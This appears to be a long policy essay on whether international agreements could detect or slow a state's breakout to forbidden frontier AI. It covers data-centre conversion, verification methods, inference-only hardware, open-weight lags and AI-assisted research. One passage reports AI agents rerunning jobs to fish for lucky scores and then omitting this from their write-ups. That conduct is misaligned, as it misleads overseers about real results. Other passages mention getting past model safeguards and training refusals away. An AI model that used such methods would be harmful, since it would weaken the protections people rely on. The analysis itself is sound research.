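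Nobody found out whether either scheme would work. The American delegate, Hugh Gibson, said that his country's geography made such control "neither feasible nor desirable", according to a press report of the time, British Wireless' *Regulation of Aviation*. The conference's Air Commission last met on 17 March 1933, the day after the date on the British draft, according to Hansard (1936). Germany left the conference that October. In June 1935 Anthony Eden, who had argued for international control at Geneva, told Parliament that there was no point in pressing for more talks (Hansard, 1935). France may never have been sincere. *France and the World Disarmament Conference* finds support in French archives for a contemporary's charge that the men behind the plan "did not mean to disarm at all".

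Vaynman and Volpe think civilian and military aircraft were always easy to tell apart. Airlines wanted comfort, range and low running costs, while air forces wanted speed and agility, so their designs diverged. Delegates to the 1932 disarmament conference had some reason to disagree, since a bomber version of a German airliner, the Junkers Ju 52, was used in combat in Spain four years later.

Both views can be right, because the military value of a converted airliner depends on the defences it meets. It is slow and vulnerable against modern fighters, but it could do terrible damage to a country that has scrapped its fighters under a disarmament treaty. Crude conversions would therefore become more valuable as states disarmed more thoroughly. A freeze on frontier AI could have a similar effect, since a model only slightly better than everyone else's would be more valuable if nobody else could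 lawfully match it.

### Where AI falls

Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone. They expect any sign of military use to lie deep in a system's code, and AI to support so many other capabilities that no state will want foreigners inspecting it. This is a prediction, since AI was not among the 29 episodes they tested. In their appendix, they also score semiconductors and high-performance computers as hard to distinguish and highly integrated, but they left both out of the test because neither is a weapon. They suggest that states regulate what others do with AI instead of what they possess, but concede that states would then detect violations only after the damage was done.

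In *The GPT Dilemma* (2024), Alan Hickey of OpenAI makes the fullest case that general-purpose models make civilian use hard to tell from military use. He applies Vaynman and Volpe's idea to each stage of building and using a model. A company can adapt a customer service model to intelligence analysis, or a logistics model to military supply, for far less than the original training cost. Hickey rates algorithms as very hard to distinguish, data as hard, and computing hardware as slightly easier. He rates weapons and other military equipment as the easiest, so he prefers limits on weapons to limits on models.

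After the First World War, the Treaty of Versailles restricted German arms manufacture, and many of Germany's 7,000 factories could make both military and commercial goods. Allied inspectors were supposed to separate machine tools for weapons from ordinary ones, but many tools could do both jobs, and one company made artillery under cover of railway work. The inspectors had to keep making surprise visits. Germany tolerated this because it had lost the war, and AI negotiators can't count on similar leverage.

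AI's generality is one reason AI Frontiers rejects nuclear nonproliferation as a model. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and the most important geopolitical use of nuclear technology is the bomb. AI has uses in almost every sector, most of them unrelated to weapons. The commentary instead recommends standards bodies, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization.

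The commentary's other point, that AI has no scarce input for suppliers to withhold, does not rule out inspection. Chemical weapons have no scarce ingredient either, and the Chemical Weapons Convention still covers nearly every country. A standards body would do little about latency. The International Civil Aviation Organization helps make air travel safe and orderly, but it does not try to stop airliners from being converted into bombers, which is what worried the delegates in 1932.

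Daley argues, against the pessimists, that large-scale AI training needs a physical site with thousands of advanced chips, electricity, cooling and fast networks. Outsiders can find such a site, and a long training run can leave evidence before the model is finished. Hickey likewise suggests that satellites and sensors might detect the power and water that training uses and the heat it produces.

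Those signs are good evidence that a large data centre exists, but weaker evidence of what it is used for. A site that serves millions of customers also uses a lot of power. Daley accepts that one cluster may host permitted research, commercial products and military work at the same time. An inspector would need records from inside, which raises the problem of espionage again.

### Civilian or military, permitted or frontier

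Vaynman and Volpe, like Hickey, ask whether an outsider can tell civilian AI from military AI. An agreement to close frontier programmes requires outsiders to tell permitted development from frontier development, and the answer need not be the same. Under a compute ceiling that applies to everybody, for example:

| | Training below the ceiling | Training above the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| **Civilian** | A bank trains a small model to detect fraud: permitted | A company trains the most capable chatbot yet: forbidden |
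| **Military** | An army trains a small model to plan supply routes: permitted | An army trains the most capable war-planning model yet: forbidden |

Inspectors who enforced this rule would not need to know what any model was for. Hickey's customer service model could move into intelligence work without breaking the agreement, because the move would not take its training over the ceiling. Daley analyses a hypothetical deal in which the United States and China declare and monitor large training runs, and its terms also do not depend on who the user is. The French weight limit of 1932 followed the same principle, since a mail plane above the limit would have had to go to an international body even if nobody meant to arm it.

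A rule about size is easier to check than a rule about purpose, so AI may be more distinguishable than Vaynman and Volpe suggest. It might belong in the same category as warships, which are also highly integrated. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers without inspectors, because foreign governments could observe shipyards. Limits on AI training would probably require more than outside observation, because nobody can tell from outside a building how many FLOP a training run uses.

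Size is also an imperfect measure of capability. Daley notes that better algorithms could let a developer reach a forbidden level of capability with a permitted amount of computing. Developers can also give a trained model new abilities by using more computing at inference. Limits on battleship tonnage had a milder version of this problem, because naval engineers could improve a ship of a given weight only so far.

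The comparison with warships is weakest on the speed of conversion, which most directly affects breakout time. Turning a freighter into a battleship would practically mean building a new ship, but a commercial data centre with a fast enough internal network may need only different software for a forbidden use.

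## Turning commercial data centres to frontier training

Suppose a government takes over a commercial data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents and uses it to train a forbidden model. If the chips again run at 40 per cent of their top speed, the site does 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP then takes about seven hours, a run of 10²⁵ about three days and a run of 10²⁶ about 29 days.

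Frontier developers now have far more chips than that. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that OpenAI had roughly 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023. Two years later OpenAI had about 1.7 million and Anthropic about 1.2 million. By May 2026 the world had around 20 million, and Epoch AI thinks the five best-resourced developers probably used less than half of them. An agreement that closed only those five companies would probably leave most of the world's AI chips running.

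A run of 10²⁶ FLOP is also large enough for a frontier model. Most of the 2026 Claude models took less, and Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, added that many took far less, according to a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), backslashN, an anonymous commenter on the forum LessWrong, points out that the figure includes reinforcement learning and calls this very bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that the statement covers only most of the models, so the strongest ones may have used more.

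The calculation of a month of chip time covers only the final training run and assumes that everything goes well. If that month were enough, the first two premises would hold easily for compute.

### What the 29 days leave out

Forty per cent of a chip's top speed is a reasonable figure for pretraining but too high for reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chips spend much of their time fetching numbers from memory instead of doing arithmetic. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes that reinforcement learning gets only 5 to 20 per cent of a chip's top speed, and its appendix goes even lower.

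Reinforcement learning can take up a large share of the computing in a training run. xAI reportedly used about as much computing for it as for pretraining when it made Grok 4 (Ord 2025, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*). If half of the 10²⁶ operations are reinforcement learning and run at 10 per cent utilisation, that half takes 58 days and the pretraining half takes 14, so the run takes 72 days instead of 29.

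Experiments and other preparatory work also take chip time, usually far more than the final run. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and Denain and Wu estimate that 9.6 per cent went on final training runs. The share was 22.6 per cent at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies. These are shares of spending, but they roughly indicate shares of chip time because companies mostly rent chips by the hour. The table applies the highest and lowest shares to the site with 100,000 chips.

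| Final run | All at 40 per cent | Half reinforcement learning | With experiments, MiniMax's share | With experiments, OpenAI's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 7 hours | 17 hours | 3 days | 8 days |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3 days | 7 days | 32 days | 75 days |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 29 days | 72 days | 10½ months | 2 years |

Two years is probably an overestimate for a government that wants only one model. OpenAI's research budget also paid for other products, ideas that failed and work on later models. A state that had closed a frontier programme would still know what its earlier experiments had found. It could run new experiments on other chips, since most experiments are small and don't need to share a site with the final run. A million chips could do in 75 days the work that takes 100,000 chips two years, although researchers would still have to see the results of one round of experiments before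 planning the next.

A country behind the frontier might need fewer experiments because it can learn from others what works. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea, but Z.ai's does not, and MiniMax's share drops to about 12 per cent if its video models are excluded. Denain and Wu think three companies are too few to settle the question.

The final training run can shrink while the total compute used in development grows. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks developing GPT-5 probably took more compute overall, since OpenAI's spending on research compute was on course to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

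### Networks and engineers

In a large training run, groups of chips work on different batches of data. After each step, the groups have to combine their results by exchanging gradients, which are lists of corrections with one entry for every number in the model. For a model with 500 billion numbers, at two bytes each, the list is a terabyte long, and the groups exchange it every few seconds. Serving users requires far less data transfer, since a group of chips that generates 200,000 tokens a second sends out less than a megabyte of text per second.

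*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) explains that efficient inference needs fast links among only dozens of chips, or perhaps a few hundred, whereas large-scale training links thousands. A company that builds a data centre only to serve models to customers could save money by leaving out the larger network, but a cloud company that rents its data centre to anyone will usually want it.

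Another difficulty is that a total in H100-equivalents combines chips of different makes, which engineers can't easily use together in a single training run. Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and has software that assigns work among them. The company says this software took "years of significant investment" to build (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). A government that had such software and the people who wrote it could quickly move chips from customers to research. Otherwise, 100,000 chips of four kinds might be much less useful than the total suggests.

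The engineering time is the least certain part of the estimate. If a company already trains and serves models in the same halls, the conversion might take days. If a site lacks the network needed for frontier training, engineers would have to buy and install switches and cables, then find the faults, which could easily take months. The first training jobs would probably fail too, since even experienced laboratories lose chip time to failed jobs and debugging.

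### Taking chips from customers

How many customers lose their service depends on what the chips were doing before. Developers have divided their compute in quite different ways:

| Developer and period | Research and training | Serving customers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about $5 billion | about $1.8 billion |
| OpenAI, 2025 | roughly half | roughly half |
| Anthropic, 2025 | about $4.1 billion | about $2.7 billion |
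| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | most of $8.9 billion | less than a third |

The figure for OpenAI's customers in 2024 and the breakdown for Anthropic in 2025 come from Epoch AI, which relied on press reports. The 2026 figures come from Anthropic's stock market filing, as reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). The accounting differs from row to row, so small differences mean little. But in every row, about half or more of the compute went to research and training.

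A developer like this could start a bigger training run without turning away any customers. Under an agreement that had closed frontier programmes, however, companies would presumably give the idle research chips to customers, as in Dean and Larsen's example of a company slowing down. A government that broke out of the agreement would then have to take those chips back.

A large state could afford to turn commercial chips to frontier training. Anthropic took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on compute, according to Forlini. If a third of that compute served customers, each dollar spent on serving them brought in about six dollars of revenue. Running 100,000 chips for 29 days takes about 69 million chip-hours, which would cost $100 million to $210 million at the rental prices that Denain and Wu use. At that ratio, the lost revenue would be $650 million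 to $1.3 billion. Using the chips for two years would cost about 26 times as much in lost revenue, or $17 billion to $34 billion.

Customers would notice, though. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to supply them in May 2026, so customers who lost their service might struggle to find another provider. Foreign governments could learn of the shortage from the news, which makes it hard to secretly take a large share of a busy industry's chips.

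### Why training and inference are harder to tell apart

Until a few years ago, anyone monitoring the machines in a data centre could have easily told training from inference. Training kept thousands of chips working in step for weeks, with heavy traffic between them. Inference ran on small groups of chips that handled separate requests, and the load rose and fell with demand.

Reinforcement learning has made training look more like inference, because much of the computing goes to generating the model's attempts at problems. For long stretches between training steps, the chips do the same kind of work as chips serving customers.

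Ord distinguishes between using more inference during training, to produce better material for the next model to learn from, and using more at deployment, when a finished model works on a task. The two have different consequences for a state that might break out.

Ord's example of the first is AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program that learned the board game Go, starting from an untrained network. The program played 25,000 games against itself, and before each move it used a lot of extra inference to search through possible continuations. This search made it play better than the network could on its own. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves found by searching, and repeated the process with the improved network. Within three days the program won 100 games to nil against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

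If the same loop worked for language models, a data centre that spent nearly all its time on inference could produce a series of stronger models. Ord cautions that Go has clear rules and a winner, that progress might stop early in other fields, and that when he wrote in October 2025 no laboratory had been seen to make the method work for language models. He also warns that companies could make their best models much more capable without anyone outside knowing. Anthropic gave a mild example in December 2026 when, as 机器之心 reported, it disclosed test results for three unreleased models, the first of them from August. The newest scored well above anything it had on sale.

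Reinforcement learning also affects what the parties to an agreement can measure. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan replied that loss is useful for research but does not account for reinforcement learning. Two models with the same loss could therefore have very different abilities.

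### More capability without a new training run

Extra inference at deployment needs no conversion. A reasoning model's answers tend to improve as it uses more tokens to work through a problem. Ord cites an estimate that ten times as much inference can help as much as three to ten times as much pretraining. He estimates that a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP might match one trained with 10²⁷ if it used 10,000 times as much inference.

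In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) tested the idea on published benchmark scores. To get 70 per cent on a set of hard science questions, models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed around 111,000 tokens, and models trained with a tenth of that needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla describes the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 25, but the token counts differ by a factor of 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude. If either factor held for each tenfold increase in training compute from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, the 10²⁴ model would need between 3,000 and 16,000 times as much inference as the 10²⁷ model, so Ord's 10,000 is about right as arithmetic.

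The rate probably doesn't hold that far. In every period that Ruiloba Portilla examined, scores stopped improving after a certain number of tokens, and models with more training scored higher with the same number of tokens. The rate also depends on the task. Of two OpenAI models released on the same day, the one with nine times as much training gained about five times as much from each extra token on a test of scientific programming. On some easier tests, the smaller model gained as much or more. Ord mentions the plateaus too but expects developers to keep pushing them back, and in Ruiloba Portilla's data, newer models use more tokens before their scores level off.

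The number of tasks would also be small. A fleet that can run a million copies of a model at ordinary effort can run only a hundred at 10,000 times the effort. That is too few to serve an economy, but a government might want to solve only a few problems, in weapons design for example. The government could spread the work over many ordinary data centres because the copies don't have to exchange gradients.

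It is hard to say how capable a permitted model is. Britain's AI Security Institute found in *More compute, more capability* that raising the limit on computing in its tests changes how capable AI agents appear and how hard a task they can solve. If regulators approve a model after testing it with little computing power, a government with a whole industry's chips may be able to get more out of it than the regulators expected.

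### What inspectors can establish

Training and inference use the same basic arithmetic, so Scher and Thiergart consider them difficult to tell apart at the level of the chip. External measurements, such as a data hall's power draw, are weak evidence when a government is trying to hide something. They become more useful if inspectors can examine the code once, record the readings that permitted work produces, and compare later readings with that record. More access can make up for missing technology, but the code is among the most sensitive things a laboratory owns.

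*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion after a literature review and 18 interviews with experts. It describes six largely independent ways to check compliance. Three are technical: security features in the chips, devices that record the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work. Baker, Kulp and colleagues expect that states could eventually be confident in such checks. But it will probably remain possible to get around the technical ones until engineers solve a long list of problems. The human ones could start with little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work.

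In much of this work, a company would declare what its chips did, and inspectors would check that the declared models, data and code account for the chip time, rather than judge whether a job looks like training. This approach is better for reinforcement learning, because inspectors could accept that a data hall is doing inference and still ask where the output goes.

The catch is how complete the accounts have to be. In a year, 100,000 H100-equivalents can do about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations at 40 per cent of top speed. The more of that time inspectors can confirm, the smaller the largest run that could fit into the rest:

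| Chip time confirmed | Computing left unexplained in a year |
|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 99 per cent | 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 99.9 per cent | 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

Confirming 99 per cent would thus rule out a secret run of 10²⁶ FLOP at this site, but not one of 10²⁵. In a country with a million chips, the unexplained amounts would be ten times as large. Very small runs are a separate problem. Baker and colleagues limit their study to work that uses thousands of chips for several months, but a run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs only a thousand chips for 29 days.

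Companies have begun to publish some of this information voluntarily. Anthropic now reports how it allocates its compute, and plans to let outside evaluators into the company to monitor these figures. This is much weaker scrutiny than an inspection by a rival government, but it suggests a company can disclose roughly how it divides its chips without revealing its methods.

### Hardware that cannot train

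The overlap between commercial and frontier computing depends partly on the technology and partly on what companies choose to buy. A bank that uses a chatbot doesn't need chips that could train the chatbot's successor. Buyers like general-purpose chips because they can use them for research one week and to serve customers the next. If a government built its civilian industry from machines that could only run trained models, premise 1 would be false for most of its chips, much as it is for a country whose reactors run on imported fuel.

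Some manufacturers already design chips for inference, and Scher and Thiergart mention Groq, Amazon's Inferentia and Sohu. They warn that people could use some of the existing chips for training without much effort, and that others may be too inflexible for it. In 2024 they estimated that suitable chips might take one to four years to develop. Anthropic's fleet gives some idea of how far this development had got by 2026, since all four chip families it uses can train models.

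A manufacturer could go further and build the model itself into the circuits. Such a chip could not be used to train a model or to run a stolen or newly trained one. Its owner would have to buy new hardware to change models, a serious drawback when models go out of date within months. Taalas, a Canadian start-up, presented a chip of this kind in early 2026, but with a small Llama model far from the frontier. Scher and Thiergart describe a milder version, in which chips would run only code approved by an international authority, for example inference on one particular model. That would be easier to update, but it would work only if a determined government could not break the locks on the chips.

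The third option is to limit the links between machines. Inspectors would divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. One group alone would need more than seven months for a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP and about 62 years for one of 10²⁶. Combining groups would hardly help, because they would have to exchange gradients over the slow links. Even if each outside link carried ten megabytes a second, over ten times what the text in the earlier example needs, exchanging a terabyte of gradients once would take more than a day, and a large run needs many thousands of exchanges.

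| Design | What it prevents | What it costs | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference-only chips | Training, if the chip is inflexible enough | Separate machines for research and permitted training | On sale, but some can also train |
| Model fixed in the circuits | Training, and running any other model | New chips for every new model | Early products with small models |
| Slow links between groups of chips | Large pretraining runs | Possible limits on image and video services; inspectors on site | Feasible with existing equipment, but no treaty requires it |

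Limits on links look the most practical of the three because they work with chips that companies already own. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could put them in place within a year and check them with cameras and visits, without seeing any code. Replacing the chips would cost far more, around $600 billion for 20 million H100-equivalents at the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100. Newer chips offer more computing for the money, though, and a government could wait for the old ones to wear out.

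A weaker limit on links has already been tried on a large scale. To comply with American export rules, Nvidia sold Chinese companies the H800, which does arithmetic as fast as the H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. Chinese developers still trained competitive models on it, so moderately slow links are not enough to prevent such training. To account for the slower links, Denain and Wu assume that pretraining on H800s reaches 15 to 35 per cent of top speed. Scher and Thiergart consider limits thousands of times stricter, which might still work, though they also worry that new training methods might need much less communication.

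A government could undo any limit on links by expelling the inspectors and rewiring the building. Installing a training network would still take time, and everyone would know what the government was doing. A restriction to fixed chips would last longer, because rewiring could not make them able to train.

These designs all limit reinforcement learning less than pretraining. Most of the work in reinforcement learning is generating the model's attempts at tasks, which inference chips can do. The attempts are text, so slow links can carry them. Only the training steps need other hardware. A state that already had a strong commercial model could skip much of pretraining, so these limits would hinder it less than a state that had to start from scratch.

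## Commercial models as a starting point and as research labour

A commercial AI model can shorten a breakout in two ways. A frontier programme can use it as a starting point, by training it further or training another model on its outputs. The programme can also use the model for research, since a model that writes code and plans experiments for customers can do the same for a government. Reactor fuel gives a nuclear weapons programme a similar starting point, but enriched uranium does not help engineers run centrifuges, so using a model for research has no close nuclear counterpart.

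### How far open-weight models trail

A government with enough chips can start from the best open-weight model even if its own companies have never trained a good one. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far such models trail the frontier by finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model, one whose developer keeps the parameters private, scored at least as high on a general index. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score about 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Claude Fable 5.2 led the closed models with 368.

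Other measures mostly give longer lags. Epoch AI's general index shows an average lag of four months since January 2026. On cyber skills, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found in October that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the lag at four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or not, so the private tests are probably the better guide to general ability.

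None of these lags measures breakout time, because Moonshot could study what American companies had already released, whereas a government trying to overtake everyone else would have no leader to follow. Laboratories may reach a given score with private models before they release one, as Raschka notes, so the real frontier may be further ahead than the public one.

The lags are better evidence of how soon everyone gets a capability that one company holds back. In spring 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own, and gave it only to selected defenders. About five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported strong abilities of the same kind in Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which anyone can download. Simple techniques got past the model's safeguards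 in 64 to 100 per cent of the paper's simulated tests. Anthropic, which published the paper, competes with Z.ai, but Barry's separate estimate is similar.

### Why the location of the weights matters

Nobody can recall a model's weights (its trained parameters) once they are published, because every download is a complete copy that works as well as the original. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. Moonshot could take its own copy offline without affecting the others, and inspectors who searched every data centre in a country could still miss a drive kept elsewhere. When Iran shipped out its uranium, by contrast, inspectors could measure what left and know that the country had that much less.

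The third premise of the argument for unavoidable latency is therefore literally true of published weights, because no agreement can remove them. An agreement can still limit their use, because the weights can't be run without chips. Just holding a model of that size in memory takes about 35 H100s, and running enough copies to carry out a research programme takes many more.

A model that customers can reach only through a foreign provider's interface leaves much less in the country, because it runs on a server abroad and only its answers come back. The provider can log requests, refuse some of them and close the account on the day a breakout becomes known. Using such a model is closer to importing electricity than to operating Iran's Bushehr reactor, which would keep running for a while on uranium already in the country if Russia stopped deliveries.

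A closed model held by a company inside the country is an intermediate case. The government could seize it, but few copies exist, so an agreement that withdrew the model would have a chance of working.

| | Foreign provider's interface | Closed model held at home | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Use during a breakout** | Until the provider cuts access | Yes, if the government takes over the company | Yes |
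| **Further training** | Only what the provider offers | Yes | Yes |
| **Removing refusals** | Difficult, and the provider may notice | Yes | Yes |
| **Withdrawal under an agreement** | The provider can do it alone | Possible if inspectors can find every copy | Impossible |

A country whose companies sell services that run on models abroad could therefore have a large AI economy and little latency from models. But it could make up much of the difference by downloading an open-weight model and accepting a lag of a few months.

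### Further training and distillation

Kimi K3.1 Pro shows how much a developer can improve a model without pretraining a new base. It was released in October 2026, about three months after Kimi K3. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the two models share the same base and differ mainly in their post-training (the training that follows pretraining), which included substantially more reinforcement learning for K3.1 Pro. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, expected the release to cut the gap between the best open-weight and closed models from 12 points to three, according to the Chinese commentary *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026). A government that held a similar base could try to improve it in the same way.

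The saving in chip time depends on how much training the starting model has already had. In the earlier example of a 72-day run, pretraining took only 14 days and reinforcement learning took the other 58. A programme that began with a pretrained model would save those 14 days, along with the experiments behind the model. A finished commercial model saves more because it has also had plenty of reinforcement learning. Developers can find out how much extra training will improve a given model only by trying it.

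With distillation, a developer can acquire some of a stronger model's ability without holding its weights. The developer sends that model many problems, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Copying worked answers is usually much cheaper than finding them by trial and error.

American companies accuse Chinese ones of distilling their models on a large scale, and IFP, an American think tank, wants federal agencies to help the American companies stop it. 佘 describes countermeasures taken before K3.1 Pro appeared, including action by three American security agencies and OpenAI's first public report on its efforts against distillation. Chinese developers released no flagship models for about two months, and some observers concluded that they had depended on distillation all along. 佘 cites K3.1 Pro's improvement under the new defences as a counterexample, and quotes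 Moonshot's explanation that K3 owed its performance to original work on its architecture. But K3.1 Pro reused a base that Moonshot had trained earlier, so its success does not settle whether Moonshot relied on distillation to make K3.

A government that held a strong model at home would face no such defences. At 200,000 tokens a second, one group of chips could generate about 17 billion tokens a day, or roughly 130,000 books' worth of text. Anyone who monitored only the chips would classify all of it as ordinary inference.

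佘 summarises the usual view as being that distillation helps followers catch up but cannot put anyone in the lead. If so, a breakout programme could use distillation to match the best permitted model but would need another method to surpass it. One candidate is the method behind AlphaGo Zero, in which a model uses extra inference and then learns from what it finds, though most research questions don't have an outcome as clear as a win in Go.

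### Models that plan experiments

AI research consists partly of writing and debugging code and partly of deciding which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose and interpret experiments, separately from how well they code. It used eight new research problems, on subjects such as selecting pretraining data and fine-tuning language models. The model under test described an experiment in words. The same coding agent always wrote the program, ran it on one H100 and reported the result, and the model then proposed the next experiment. Each attempt ended after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours of elapsed time.

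For comparison, 24 human experts used the same coding agent and had the same budgets. They had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Nvidia, and they planned their experiments without AI help. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best attempt became the standard.

Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the expert standard, so it would need a little over 17 hours of chip time to reach a score that takes the expert 40. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, against $9,123 for an expert. The efficiency of the best models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the quality of their final results, regardless of compute, had doubled only about every 15 months.

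The figure of 2.3 is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The problems also suited the models because each came with a quick and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring on four problems, the efficiency of an older model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. Four problems are too few to rule out chance, and the experts had the scores when they did their work.

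They also looked for original ideas and found no component that was new to the literature in any of the 540 submissions from 18 models. The experts' submissions on these problems had none either.

Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 both refused to work on one of the eight problems. A customer using either model through an interface would have to accept that, but a government with the weights could probably train the refusals away.

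### Models that work alone

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) set a harder task. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a post-training method. They compared the results with a method from a recent human paper that neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Sol's method achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, after a correction for how slowly it trained. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

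Both models also reran nearly identical training jobs until one scored better by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns at the time as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its final write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's write-up omitted them. A programme that relied on such agents would need people who could tell a real gain from a lucky rerun.

A breakout programme could often use methods that others had already published, so failure to invent one might not matter much. But GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that had apparently memorised the human paper, still fell short of the original result, although it did best of all by partly rebuilding the paper's method.

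Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 in model credit, and chips for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

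The agents began with ideas close to the authors' own but dropped them after tests on small or artificial datasets. They answered criticism by adding caveats and finished with more than half of their credit unspent. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced nearly all of these failures. However, two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew they were reading an AI system's work.

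The results are compatible, because models do well when a quick score shows whether an experiment has worked and badly when they have to judge that for themselves. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found the same pattern in November, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's staff asked models to design new tests of AI systems and judged none of the designs useful. The weaker results may soon be out of date. Opus 4.8, which wrote the rejected papers, was 0.84 times as efficient as the experts in Jaffe and Sherburn's test, while Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient.

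Models can already do some of the work of training other models further. PostTrainBench is a test in which agents improve small open-weight models. *ImportAI 449* reports that the best scores rose from 9.9 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 23.2 per cent for Opus 4.6 in about six months. Both models are now several generations old.

### How much time the help could save

People running a breakout would set the direction, check results and hand over the parts that models do well, as AI companies already do. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much this speeds up a working laboratory. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that improves AI), gives the central estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March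 2024 and October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to three times. AI probably caused most of the increase.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate. The estimate also applies to a company with some of the world's best researchers, a great deal of compute and access to its own unreleased models, and a breakout programme might have none of these.

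Jaffe and Sherburn's result allows a rough calculation for a single part of the work. The first row of the table below gives the earlier estimates for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 chips, experiments included. The other rows assume that models make the experiments more efficient and that the final run still takes 72 days:

| Efficiency of experiments | Total at OpenAI's share | Total at MiniMax's share |
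|---|---|---|
| Experts without AI | 25 months | 10½ months |
| 1.15 times the experts' | 22 months | 9½ months |
| 2.3 times | 12 months | 6 months |
| 4.37 times | 7½ months | 4 months |

This assumes that a result from single chips and 40-hour budgets carries over to large clusters, which nobody has shown. It also assumes that the government can use the best closed model. If efficiency doubles every three months, an open-weight model three months behind Opus 5.5 would reach about 1.15 times the experts' efficiency, and one six months behind would do worse than the experts, although far more cheaply. On these figures, a government limited to published weights might save one to three months, while one with its own frontier company might save four months to a year.

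Faster experiments don't shorten the final run, so the total can't fall below 72 days on those chips. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an AI as Normal Technology essay by two leaders of the study with the rejected papers, makes the same point about AI research in general. If some steps stay slow, speeding up the others even a hundredfold gives only a small overall gain.

### The permitted level counts twice

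A stronger permitted model reduces the work needed to develop the forbidden one and does more of the work that remains. In the hypothetical cases below, the distance is the number of months researchers would need to get from the permitted model to the forbidden one without AI help. The speed-ups are the low, central and high figures from METR's estimate for Anthropic.

| Permitted models | Distance remaining | Speed-up | Breakout time |
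|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 24 months | 1.3 times | 18½ months |
| Middling | 12 months | 2 times | 6 months |
| Strong | 6 months | 3 times | 2 months |

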